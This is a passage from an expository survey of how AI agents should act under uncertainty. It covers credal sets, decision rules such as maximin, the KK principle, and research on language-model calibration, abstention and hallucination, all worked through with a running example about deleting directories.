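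|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, network with distance-aware layers | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble reported the same uncertainty on both versions, although its error nearly tripled. The methods trained on pairs adjusted.

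Second-order calibration also limits how far the model's probability is likely to be from θ. For any β between 0 and 1, the chance that the two differ by at least $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ is at most β, where V is the reported variance. This bound is weak when the payoffs are lopsided. With V = 0.0036 and β = 0.05, it shows only that θ has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.27 of 0.97. For the same bound to put θ within 0.02 of 0.97, and so above the 0.95 threshold, the standard deviation would have to be below about 0.0045.

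The same paper offers a rule for when to abstain. The rule divides the probability the model gives a response before cheating by the probability it gives after seeing that same response as the first answer. If this ratio is C, the system responds only when 1 − C is below β. If the model is calibrated on pairs, at most a fraction β of its responses will then be ones that the process it imitates would never produce. In a small grid world, Johnson and colleagues trained a model on routes taken by experts who always knew which part of a frozen lake was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When it could, it took the short way across the lake. When it couldn't, the rule with β = 0.05 ruled out the routes that might cross the patch, and the model took a safe path.

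The rule held less consistently for language. A small model trained to make statements about the digits of π mostly stayed within the bound, but it gave some malformed answers a ratio of 10,000 or more, although a calibrated model's ratio can't exceed 1.

Ahdritz and colleagues generalize the idea from the variance to the whole distribution. A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all the inputs that receive a given second-order distribution, the true values of θ follow that distribution. They prove that the aleatoric part of the entropy split then equals the real aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over those inputs. The proof makes no assumptions about how the world generates the data, whereas the usual justification for Bayesian methods requires the true rule to be in the model class. With k labels per input, a model can approximate higher-order calibration with an error that shrinks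 in proportion to 1/√k. Two labels per input are enough for a version of the split that uses squared error instead of entropy.

Getting those labels is the main obstacle. Several people can label one photograph, and a small model learning from a larger one can query it repeatedly. But a patient's illness has one outcome, and Ahdritz and colleagues say that in such cases no method can separate the two kinds of uncertainty among inputs that the model can't tell apart. On a file server, the agent gets pairs only where directories match in everything it can observe. It can find many matching log folders but none that match D, and its calibration on the others is an average over directories unlike D.

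## Acting on a set of probabilities

For directory C, one estimator gives 0.999 and the other 0.941. The agent arrived at 0.97 by assuming that each has a 50% chance of being right. But if "equally credible" means only that nothing in the evidence favors either estimator, the agent can keep both estimates without weighting them. Its uncertainty state is then a credal set, which for C runs from 0.941 to 0.999.

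Mahtani lists Isaac Levi (1974) and Peter Walley (1991) among the many writers who have proposed ranges instead of single probabilities. In *On Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi argued that a person can suspend judgment between probability distributions. She may compare her options using any distribution that her evidence leaves open, but she has no reason to settle on one. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) quotes the view of Walley, a statistician, that when evidence about a claim is scarce, probabilities should be imprecise "to reflect the lack of information". Weirich says in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that thinking harder does not help, because reflection cannot replace missing information.

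Walley defined the ends of the range through bets. The *lower probability* of a claim is the highest price someone would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The *upper probability* is the lowest price at which she would sell one. With C's range, she would pay up to 94.1 cents for a ticket on "C is unused" and sell one for 99.9 cents or more. She would not trade at prices between those two. Both prices would be 97 cents if she had a single probability of 0.97.

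Researchers usually take a credal set to be convex, meaning it includes every weighted average of its members. Making C convex adds all the probabilities between the two estimates. The expected payoff of deleting is 20p − 19, so it ranges from −0.18 to 0.98.

### Four rules for choosing

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose with such a set. Four of them are:

- *Maximin expected utility* picks the option whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest.
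- *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, permits an option if it is best under at least one member of the set.
- *Maximality*, Walley's rule, permits an option unless some other option is better under every member.
- *Bewley's rule*, named after the economist Truman Bewley, keeps the default unless another option is better under every member.

Maximin leaves C alone, because deleting it has a lowest expected payoff of −0.18, while leaving it alone has an expected payoff of 0 throughout the set. Bewley's rule also leaves C alone, because deleting is worse than the default when the probability is 0.941. E-admissibility permits either option, because deleting is best at 0.999 and leaving C alone is best at 0.941. Maximality also permits either, because neither option is better at every probability in the set. A rule for acting must select one option, so E-admissibility and maximality need a tiebreaker.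 Levi's tiebreaker compares the worst outcomes of the permitted options, which again favors leaving C alone.

The agent can justify deleting C without knowing the estimators' exact weights, which weakens the case for leaving C alone. If the 0.999 estimator has weight w, the probability that C is unused is 0.941 + 0.058w, which is above 0.95 whenever w is above about 0.16. The agent therefore needs grounds only for giving the more optimistic estimator a chance of about 16% or more of being right. If "equally credible" supports that much, the credal set should be narrower and all four rules would choose deletion.

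The result changes if the system can also ask the owner. Suppose the owner always answers correctly and asking lowers the payoff by 0.2. The expected payoff of asking is then p − 0.2, which is between 0.74 and 0.80 for C. Under maximin and Bewley's rule, the system asks. The other two rules rule out leaving C alone but allow either asking or deleting. Under the max-min rule for prediction sets, which ignores how likely the worst outcome is, the system never asks about C.

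With three options, E-admissibility and maximality can also give different results. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.96. Leaving C alone is then better than asking when p is below 0.95, and deleting is better from 0.95 up, so E-admissibility rules out asking. But maximality permits it, because asking beats deleting when p is 0.941 and beats leaving C alone when p is 0.999. Bradley describes maximality, which Walley favored, as more permissive than Levi's E-admissibility.

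### From a record to a set

A and B have records instead of conflicting estimators, so the agent has to turn counts into a range. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use *relative likelihood*, which compares how well a candidate probability fits the data with how well the best-fitting one does. If k of n comparable directories were unused and $\hat p = k/n$, the set contains every p for which

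$$\left(\frac{p}{\hat p}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\right)^{n-k}\ge\alpha.$$

A lower α gives a larger set. With α = 0.15, the set is close to a 95% confidence interval when n is large. The table uses this value for A and B. D has no comparable cases, so its set contains every probability from 0 to 1.

| Directory | Probability unused | Expected payoff of deleting | Expected payoff of asking | Maximin without asking | Maximin with asking |
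|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.958 to 0.979 | 0.17 to 0.59 | 0.76 to 0.78 | Delete | Ask |
| B | 0.862 to 0.998 | −1.76 to 0.96 | 0.66 to 0.80 | Leave alone | Ask |
| C | 0.941 to 0.999 | −0.18 to 0.98 | 0.74 to 0.80 | Leave alone | Ask |
| D | 0 to 1 | −19 to 1 | −0.20 to 0.80 | Leave alone | Leave alone |

If the agent can't ask, maximin treats A differently from the other three. An agent that gives all four a probability of 0.97 can't do this. The last column is less reassuring, because the agent won't ask about D, the case it knows least about, even though the owner is always right and the penalty for asking is small. Maximin rejects asking because the set includes the possibility that D is certainly in use, in which case the question would gain nothing.

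### Larger sets for higher stakes

Multiplying every payoff by 100 leaves the threshold for a single probability at 0.95. The decision under maximin with a fixed set of probabilities doesn't change either, though many people would want better evidence before risking a loss a hundred times larger.

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed a model that also accounts for the stakes. The agent has a series of nested credal sets instead of one. The smallest contains only the probabilities the agent considers most plausible. Larger sets include more probabilities, so the agent can be more confident that they contain the right one. A separate function assigns a set to each level of stakes, and higher stakes require a larger set. If every member of the assigned set favors the same option, the agent takes it. Otherwise it defers, for example by passing the decision to a person.

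Relative likelihood provides a suitable series for A and B, with α falling as the stakes rise. A's set doesn't reach down to 0.95 until α is below about 0.008, so the agent can delete A at fairly high stakes. B's set reaches 0.95 as soon as α is below about 0.91, so the agent would delete B only at stakes so low that it could ignore almost every value except the best-fitting one. It would defer on D at any stakes, because no evidence narrows D's set.

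The function from stakes to sets represents the agent's caution rather than its beliefs, so the agent's confidence in each range stays the same when the payoffs change, as its knowledge does on Brown's view. Somebody still has to choose the function and, for C, decide which narrower ranges deserve more confidence, since the two estimators come without counts. This simple version also ignores what is lost by deferring and how good the other person's judgment is, which determine whether deferring is worthwhile.

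### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a rational person has a single probability for each hypothesis rather than a set of them. In his example, Sally is offered two bets, one right after the other, with one against a hypothesis H and one on it. Each bet wins her $15 if it is correct and loses her $10 if it is not. She knows both offers are coming and learns nothing about H in between. If she takes both, she gains $5 for certain, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

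Suppose her credence in H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The bet against H then has an expected payoff between −$5 and $12.50, and the bet on H between −$7.50 and $10. If she considers each bet separately, maximin and Bewley's rule require her to refuse both, and the other two rules permit her to refuse both. With a single probability, she could not justify refusing both, because the bet against H is favorable below 0.6 and the bet on H above 0.4, so at least one is always favorable.

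A defender of credal sets can reply that Sally should compare whole plans. Taking both bets is better than refusing both under every member of the set, so none of the four rules lets her refuse both. Elga objects that she would then accept the second bet only because she had accepted the first, even though the second bet's payoffs, her evidence about H, and the value to her of an extra dollar are the same either way.

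The defender can answer that the bet on H exposes her to a possible loss if she takes it alone, but removes one if she already holds the bet against H. Whether that is a good reason depends on whether she may care about exposure to an unknown probability, which the two sides dispute. Elga's argument has less force for the directories, where the risks don't cancel out. Deleting a second directory like C adds to the possible loss from trusting the wrong estimator.

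### When evidence widens the set

New evidence can also widen a credal set, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and the agent knows nothing about whether directory D is unused. The probability of heads is 0.5, while the probability θ that D is unused could be anything from 0 to 1. A colleague who has seen the coin and knows whether D is in use reports that they "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and D is unused, or it landed tails and D is in use.

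Under each member of the set, the coin and the directory are independent, so

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.5\,\theta}{0.5\,\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta)}=\theta.$$

The probability of heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to anything between 0 and 1. If the colleague had reported that they didn't match, the probability would be 1 − θ, which can also be anything between 0 and 1. The agent therefore knows in advance that either report will widen the range.

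This can make free information harmful. Suppose an agent using maximin can take a bet that wins 1.20 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before the report, the bet has an expected payoff of 0.10, so the agent accepts it. After either report, the lowest expected payoff is −1, so the agent refuses it. An agent that expects this should pay up to 0.10 to avoid hearing the report. Free information never has negative expected value for an agent with a single probability distribution.

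Bradley and others defend imprecise probabilities against this objection. One reply is that the wider range is correct, because the report links the coin to a question on which the agent has no evidence. Another is that the agent can commit to the bet before it hears the report. Taking the bet whatever the colleague reports has an expected payoff of 0.10 under every member of the set. This avoids the loss only if the agent keeps to the plan when maximin requires it to withdraw.

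### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest range

An agent scored by a rule such as the Brier score expects the lowest penalty when it reports the probability it actually has. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score gives an agent the same incentive to report a range of probabilities honestly.

An extension of the Brier score to ranges of probabilities fails to reward some honest reports. Suppose the score gives the report "0.941 to 0.999" a penalty of x if the directory is unused and y if it is in use. If some single probability has penalties no higher than x and y respectively, the agent does at least as well by reporting that number, whether or not the directory is in use, so the score doesn't reward it for reporting the range. If there is no such number, some agent whose belief is a single probability expects a lower penalty from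 reporting the range than from reporting that probability.

Seidenfeld and his colleagues also showed that a score can reward honest ranges if it consists of several numbers compared in a fixed order and the agent follows certain decision rules. But developers usually train a network by minimizing one number, so they can't simply train it to report an honest range. Evidential networks have a similar problem, because ordinary labels don't reward an honest second-order distribution. Developers can still measure how often the actual frequency falls inside the reported ranges and how well the resulting decisions turn out.

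### Sets that never shrink

A cautious rule combined with a very wide set of priors can keep an agent from ever acting. The agent might try to start without any opinion by including every Beta distribution in its set. Some of those priors are equivalent to having already seen a million directories in use, and others a billion. No matter how many unused directories the agent sees, some prior in the set outweighs them, so the range of probabilities never narrows.

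Walley's remedy was to limit how much evidence a prior can count for. If each prior counts for two cases, the probability after k unused directories out of n runs from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2). For A, that is 0.968 to 0.970, so an agent using maximin deletes it. For B, it is 0.906 to 0.969, so the agent leaves it alone. With no earlier evidence, the agent has to see 39 unused directories in a row before it will delete one, compared with 19 under the uniform prior. The agent can now learn, but someone still has to choose how many cases a prior counts for, and the evidence doesn't determine that choice any more than it determines the choice of a single prior.

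### Sets from neural networks

The simplest way to get a credal set from neural networks is to take the lowest and highest probabilities that an ensemble gives. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble whose networks share a frozen language model and judge features of a text, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service. For the sentence "The waiter was efficient, I suppose", a 60% probability of praise could arise because the model has seen few such hedges, or because people would disagree about what the reviewer meant.

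Mukherjee and colleagues measure two kinds of uncertainty. The first is how much the networks disagree, and the second is how much human annotators disagree, which they train a separate output to predict. The system handles a case automatically when both are low and abstains when both are high. If only the disagreement among the networks is high, the case calls for more data. If only the predicted disagreement among annotators is high, it calls for human review.

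The evidence for this routing is uneven. On restaurant reviews, one version's predicted annotator disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual disagreement. Disagreement among its networks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the system's errors, and only 0.09 on a dataset of emotions. An agent that automated every case on which the networks agreed would therefore still make many mistakes.

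Networks trained on the same data can also agree about an input unlike anything in that data. Löhr and colleagues address this by applying relative likelihood separately to each new input. They give each training example a weight between 0 and 1, according to how close the network's internal representation of it is to that of the new input. The total weight replaces n in the formula for the directories. The resulting range is narrow for a familiar input and near 0 to 1 for an input with no close neighbors, as it should be for D.

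Löhr and colleagues tested this on images of blood cells that they corrupted more and more severely. As accuracy fell, the method's sets grew substantially, while those from other credal methods grew only slightly. The sets also helped to separate familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones. In one test, an unfamiliar image got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best alternatives. The method depends on distances between the network's internal representations, so it shares the main weakness of the epistemic classifier.

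### Sets compared with distributions

An ensemble's predictions can form either a credal set or a second-order distribution. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared the two using the same predictions. They formed the distribution by weighting each prediction equally, and the set by taking the lowest and highest probability predicted for each class. They computed three uncertainty scores from each representation, for six types of model and ten training runs per setting.

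The selective prediction tests measured accuracy on the accepted cases, averaged over all rejection rates. On CIFAR-10, the best uncertainty score based on a distribution gave 0.9823 and the best based on a set gave 0.9822. On medical images, the best of each kind tied at 0.9633. The choice of score mattered more than the choice between a distribution and a set. A common score for credal sets, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, gave the lowest average on every test, with 0.9764 on CIFAR-10.

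Wang and colleagues found clearer differences in detecting unfamiliar inputs. When they mixed photographs from CIFAR-10 with pictures of house numbers, the best set-based score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.830, compared with 0.817 for the best distribution-based score and 0.766 for mutual information, the usual choice. That set-based score requires a calculation over every subset of the possible labels, so it becomes impractical when there are many.

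The comparison doesn't settle which representation is better for acting, because every score reduces the set or distribution to one number and ranks cases by it. None of the scores tests maximin or any other rule that combines a set with payoffs. Both representations contain the same two estimates for directory C, but the agent deletes C if it averages them and leaves it alone if it uses maximin, however well either method ranks C against other directories.

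### Guarding against rare losses

Maximin protects an agent against a wrong probability, but it still averages over outcomes. If the agent knows that A has a 0.97 probability of being unused, it deletes A under maximin despite the 3% chance of losing 19. Löhr and colleagues add protection against such losses with *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average loss in the worst share τ of cases. With τ = 0.05, the worst 5% of outcomes from deleting A consists of the 3% in which the agent loses 19 and another 2% in which it gains 1. Their average payoff is −11, so the agent leaves A alone. It would delete a directory only if the directory's probability of being unused were above 0.9975.

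Their full rule counts only the part of each loss above a threshold v, and picks the prediction f for which the expected excess is lowest under the worst member q of the credal set $\mathcal Q$:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{Y\sim q}\big[(\ell(f,Y)-v)_+\big].$$

Here ℓ is the loss, and v is chosen on held-out data. The resulting predictions are deliberately uncalibrated. In one of the paper's examples, the true probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, and the rule outputs about 0.61 and 0.39 to avoid a large penalty if the less likely outcome occurs. An agent shouldn't compare such a number with a payoff threshold of 0.95, because the number already includes an allowance for bad outcomes.

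In a simulated driving task, a short route crosses three hazardous cells. It has a better average reward than a long, safe route, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. Each agent plans from a fixed record that contains only k observations of each hazardous cell. An agent that maximizes estimated average reward always takes the short route. An agent that minimizes CVaR using the estimated crash probabilities also takes it if the record contains no crashes, because it then estimates the probability of a crash as zero. The agent that minimizes CVaR over a credal set never crashed, whatever the value of k.

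If the three cells are equally dangerous, each has a crash probability of about 10%, and there is a 35% chance of seeing no crash in ten crossings of one cell. With α = 0.15, the credal set after ten safe crossings still includes every crash probability up to 17%. The set therefore protects the agent when it has few observations. Once the crash probability is well known, only CVaR keeps the agent off the short route. This caution lowers its average reward, which is worthwhile only if a crash is worse than the reward reflects or the operator can't absorb the loss.

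In a test on corrupted medical images, the method matched or beat the other risk-averse methods on conditional value at risk (CVaR) at every level of corruption, and it lost little average performance when the corruption was mild. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction.

### Language models that answer only when their versions agree

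Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, built credal sets for language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, they trained five *adapters*, small sets of additional weights that each produce a slightly different version of the model. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest that any version gives it. The model commits to an answer whose lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. If there is no such answer, it returns all the answers that remain possible.

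With only two possible answers, this rule amounts to requiring a lower probability above 0.5. The model would therefore commit to "C is unused", whose lower probability is 0.941. That doesn't justify deleting C, because the rule ignores the payoffs. Manchingal and colleagues also give a maximin version for a system that gains 1 from a right answer and loses κ from a wrong one. The system commits only if the answer's lower probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), the usual payoff threshold. With κ = 19, the threshold is 0.95, so the model abstains on C.

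Open-ended answers need an extra step, because the versions may agree on an answer but word it differently. When asked what families make for a festival, some versions of one model began with "special" and others with "Special", so the probability of "special" ranged from 0.029 to 0.938. The system therefore writes out several likely answers, groups those that every version judges to mean the same, and adds up their probabilities. Each version also gives some probability to answers the system never wrote out. The system adds this probability to the upper probability of every group, which makes the system more cautious.

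The table gives the ranges across the three models, with 250 questions per model in each row. CoQA consists of questions about a passage.

| Questions | Share committed | Accuracy when committed | Accuracy of the leading answer on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA, passage replaced with a wrong one | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
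| TriviaQA with a passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

The last row shows that this caution can lose an operator most of the system's useful answers. With a passage to read, each model's leading answer was right more often than without one, yet the models committed to far fewer answers. Much of the problem was a difference in formatting that had nothing to do with the facts. One version copied the lowercase style of the training answers while the others used capitals, which spread the probability over many wordings, including ones the system never wrote out.

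The high accuracy in that row is also weak evidence. Two of the models answered only three questions each, all correctly, and the third got 15 of 16 right. By the exact bound for held-out data, the error rate could be as high as 63% for the first two models and 26% for the third. The evidence for the maximin version is similarly limited. At κ = 4, one model answered 16% of the CoQA questions without an error, but that is only about 40 answers, so its error rate could still be as high as 7%.

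On multiple-choice questions, where wording isn't an issue, the models committed on 73 to 91% of questions, with accuracies from 89 to 98%. Keeping the adapters separate improved ranking only modestly. When one of the models, Gemma, answered the 80% of CoQA questions it was most confident about, its accuracy was 85.0% with the credal score and 84.5% with a score based on the average of the same five versions.

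All five versions can agree on a wrong answer, because they come from one base model and can inherit the same errors. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the CoQA passage with the wrong one, the models withheld nearly all their answers, but at least two thirds of the answers they still gave were wrong. Adding more adapters can only widen the bounds on a fixed list of answers. Running five versions also takes five times the computation of running one.

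The lower bounds can also be too high. Manchingal and colleagues grouped the answers to the multiple-choice questions by confidence and checked whether each group's accuracy fell within its average bounds. It did in 24 of 30 groups, and in the other six it was below the lower bound. One model's most confident group, on a dataset its adapters weren't trained on, had an average lower probability of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.94. With the directory payoffs, an agent that trusted that lower bound would act on those answers and lose 0.20 on average.

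## Whether a system can tell which state it is in

The lower bounds from credal language models were sometimes too high. An agent that trusts such a bound can conclude that it has passed a threshold of 0.95 when it has not. Even if its acting rule were correct and it applied the rule correctly, it would then act when it should abstain, because it would be wrong about its own uncertainty state.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

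Some philosophers accept the *KK principle*, which holds that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. If it were true, an agent that may act only on what it knows could always find out when it was allowed to act.

Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) contains the best-known argument against the principle. Mr Magoo looks at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can't judge its height to the nearest inch, but he knows that it isn't 0 inches tall. The argument runs as follows:

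1. For every number i, Magoo knows this about his eyesight: if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he doesn't know that it isn't i inches tall.
2. Suppose he knows that the tree isn't i inches tall. By the KK principle, he can know that he knows this.
3. From steps 1 and 2 he can deduce that the tree isn't i + 1 inches tall, so he can know that as well.
4. Starting at 0 and repeating the deduction 666 times, he can come to know that the tree isn't 666 inches tall. But it is, and nobody can know something false.

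Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false. Step 1 expresses a *margin for error*, meaning that someone knows a claim only if it is also true in cases too similar to the actual one for them to tell apart. Defenders of the principle can instead deny that Magoo knows step 1 for every i, or that knowledge is preserved through hundreds of deductions.

An agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. Suppose a directory is unused if nobody has opened it for at least 200 days. The agent knows this rule, but it has to estimate the number of days from indirect clues, and it can't rule out any figure within 10 days of the true one. If the true figure is 215, the agent can't rule out anything from 205 to 225. The directory is unused at all of these figures, so the agent knows that it is unused. But if the true figure were 205, the agent couldn't rule out 195, so it wouldn't know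 that the directory is unused. Since the agent can't rule out 205, it doesn't know that it knows.

In this example, the agent needs at least 210 days to know that a directory is unused and at least 220 to know that it knows. At 215 days, the rule "delete only what you know to be unused" therefore permits the agent to delete the directory, but the agent can't tell that it has permission. Requiring the agent to know that it knows doesn't help, because between 220 and 230 days it can't tell whether it meets the stricter requirement.

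The agent can even know something while having little reason to think that it does. At exactly 210 days, it can't rule out any of the 21 whole numbers from 200 to 220, and only 11 of them are values at which it would know that the directory was unused. If all 21 are equally likely, the probability that it knows is 52%. In *Very Improbable Knowing* (2014), Williamson argues that this probability can be very low.

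A defender of the KK principle can object that, unlike Mr Magoo, a program can read its own estimate exactly. If the estimate is 215 days and the program knows that its estimates are never off by more than 10 days, it knows that the true figure is at least 205 days, and it can know that it knows this. But the program needs to know its maximum error, and that figure comes from past cases. Directory D is unlike any the program has met, so it may have no way to find out whether the figure still applies.

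Designers can write rules whose conditions a program can always check, such as "delete if the output is above 0.95", but an output above 0.95 may not justify deletion. A rule that requires the output to be calibrated, or the agent to know something, comes closer to what justifies acting. However, the agent may be unable to tell reliably whether such a rule's condition is met.

An agent can also be uncertain without assessing itself. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, distinguishes a system's attitude of uncertainty from uncertainty in the information it holds. A person may be completely sure that intelligent aliens live on some distant planet although the evidence leaves it open, or doubt that he could learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that he could. Small children and animals can be uncertain without having any beliefs about what they know.

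On Rosa's account, what a stored number represents depends partly on its effects. Suppose a program stores the pair "unused, 0.97" for a directory. If the program is uncertain, the pair should lead it to answer 0.03, not 1, when somebody asks whether the directory is in use. For language models, this suggests testing whether a model contains accurate information about its own errors and whether that information affects its behavior.

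### What language models can report about their answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early large test of the first question in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, which is a bad sign for a system that should abstain when no available answer is right.

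In "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", a model answered open-ended questions and then gave the probability that each answer was true, called P(True). These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and better when the model first saw several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. Models trained on trivia questions could partly predict which arithmetic, coding and story-completion problems they would get right, but their probabilities on those new tasks were poorly calibrated. The same problem arises with Directory D.

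A model might estimate P(IK) just by recognizing hard questions. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions were partly specific to the model.

More recent work finds that models contain information about their errors that their self-reports leave out. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Orgad and colleagues used a simple classifier to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones based on its internal activations. For one model and dataset, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while asking the model directly scored 0.74. But the classifiers transferred poorly between datasets, so an engineer can't train one on trivia and rely on it elsewhere.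 In another study, Lindsey injected a representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its own state. The most capable models tested succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

### Whether confidence affects the choice to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence when they decide to abstain. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave 1,000 factual questions with four options each to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

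1. Each model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice, calibrated on another 1,000 questions, and separately asked it to rate its confidence in words.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers changed Gemma's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, and measured how often it abstained.
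4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold.

Confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of the alternatives the researchers tested, such as the topic and wording of the question. Gemma abstained less when the researchers raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. In the last phase, the models adjusted their behavior to the stated threshold. Confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention, even after the researchers accounted for the models' probabilities, but it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

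The evidence from the third phase is weaker than it may appear. To find the direction for pushing the activations, Kumaran and colleagues compared 25 questions where Gemma strongly favored its best answer over abstaining with 25 where it did so weakly or not at all. The average probability of abstaining was 0.12 in the first group and 0.27 in the second. The direction may therefore partly encode a tendency to pick the fifth option, abstaining, in which case pushing along it would change the abstention rate even if confidence played no separate role.

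In the second phase, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. A model that abstained may therefore have concluded that none of the options was right, rather than being unsure which one was. Kumaran and colleagues also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the results cover only models that already abstained more often.

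Agolli cites a study that seems to conflict with these results. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Jiawei Wang and colleagues found that the confidence that models stated in words didn't guide whether they abstained, even when the penalties for errors made abstaining the best choice. Both findings could be right, because following an instruction to abstain below 95% confidence is easier than working out from payoffs of +1 and −19 that the threshold is 95%. An operator who finds that a model only follows stated thresholds can calculate the threshold and put it in the prompt.

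### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes a model should abstain because the question can't be answered as asked. "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" has no answer without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the source of this example, is a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Besides missing details, the questions involve false premises, unclear intentions, matters of opinion, unknown facts, and events after the model's training. The main measure is *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Asking for the missing detail counts as abstaining.

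Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters did about as well on average as the 8-billion-parameter version.

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. Training for reasoning made the models more accurate on answerable questions but, surprisingly, reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most.

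Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) further improved its accuracy. Its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems with missing information and fell on another. More reasoning had mixed effects on o1.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. An operator could stop the agent when doubt appears in its reasoning, but when Kirichenko and colleagues counted such doubts as abstentions, they also caught more questions that the model should have answered. This happened especially with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to keep questioning its own work.

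These figures depend on an automatic grader, Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 88% of a hand-labeled sample. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But models available in spring 2026 still failed many of AgentAbstain's paired tasks, so the broader problem was still unsolved then.

A prompt that described when to abstain improved recall without causing much unnecessary abstention. Some of the failure therefore comes from models' default behavior, which training largely determines, and not from an inability to recognize the problem.

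### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes models' confident errors to how developers train and test them. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They attribute such errors partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong after this stage.

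Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while saying "I don't know" or asking for clarification scores 0, so a model gets the best expected score by never abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

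They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above 0 exactly when p > t. This is the payoff threshold for acting, turned around so that the examiner picks the threshold and derives the penalty.

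| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −7.00 |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) A target of 0.95 reproduces the directory payoffs exactly.

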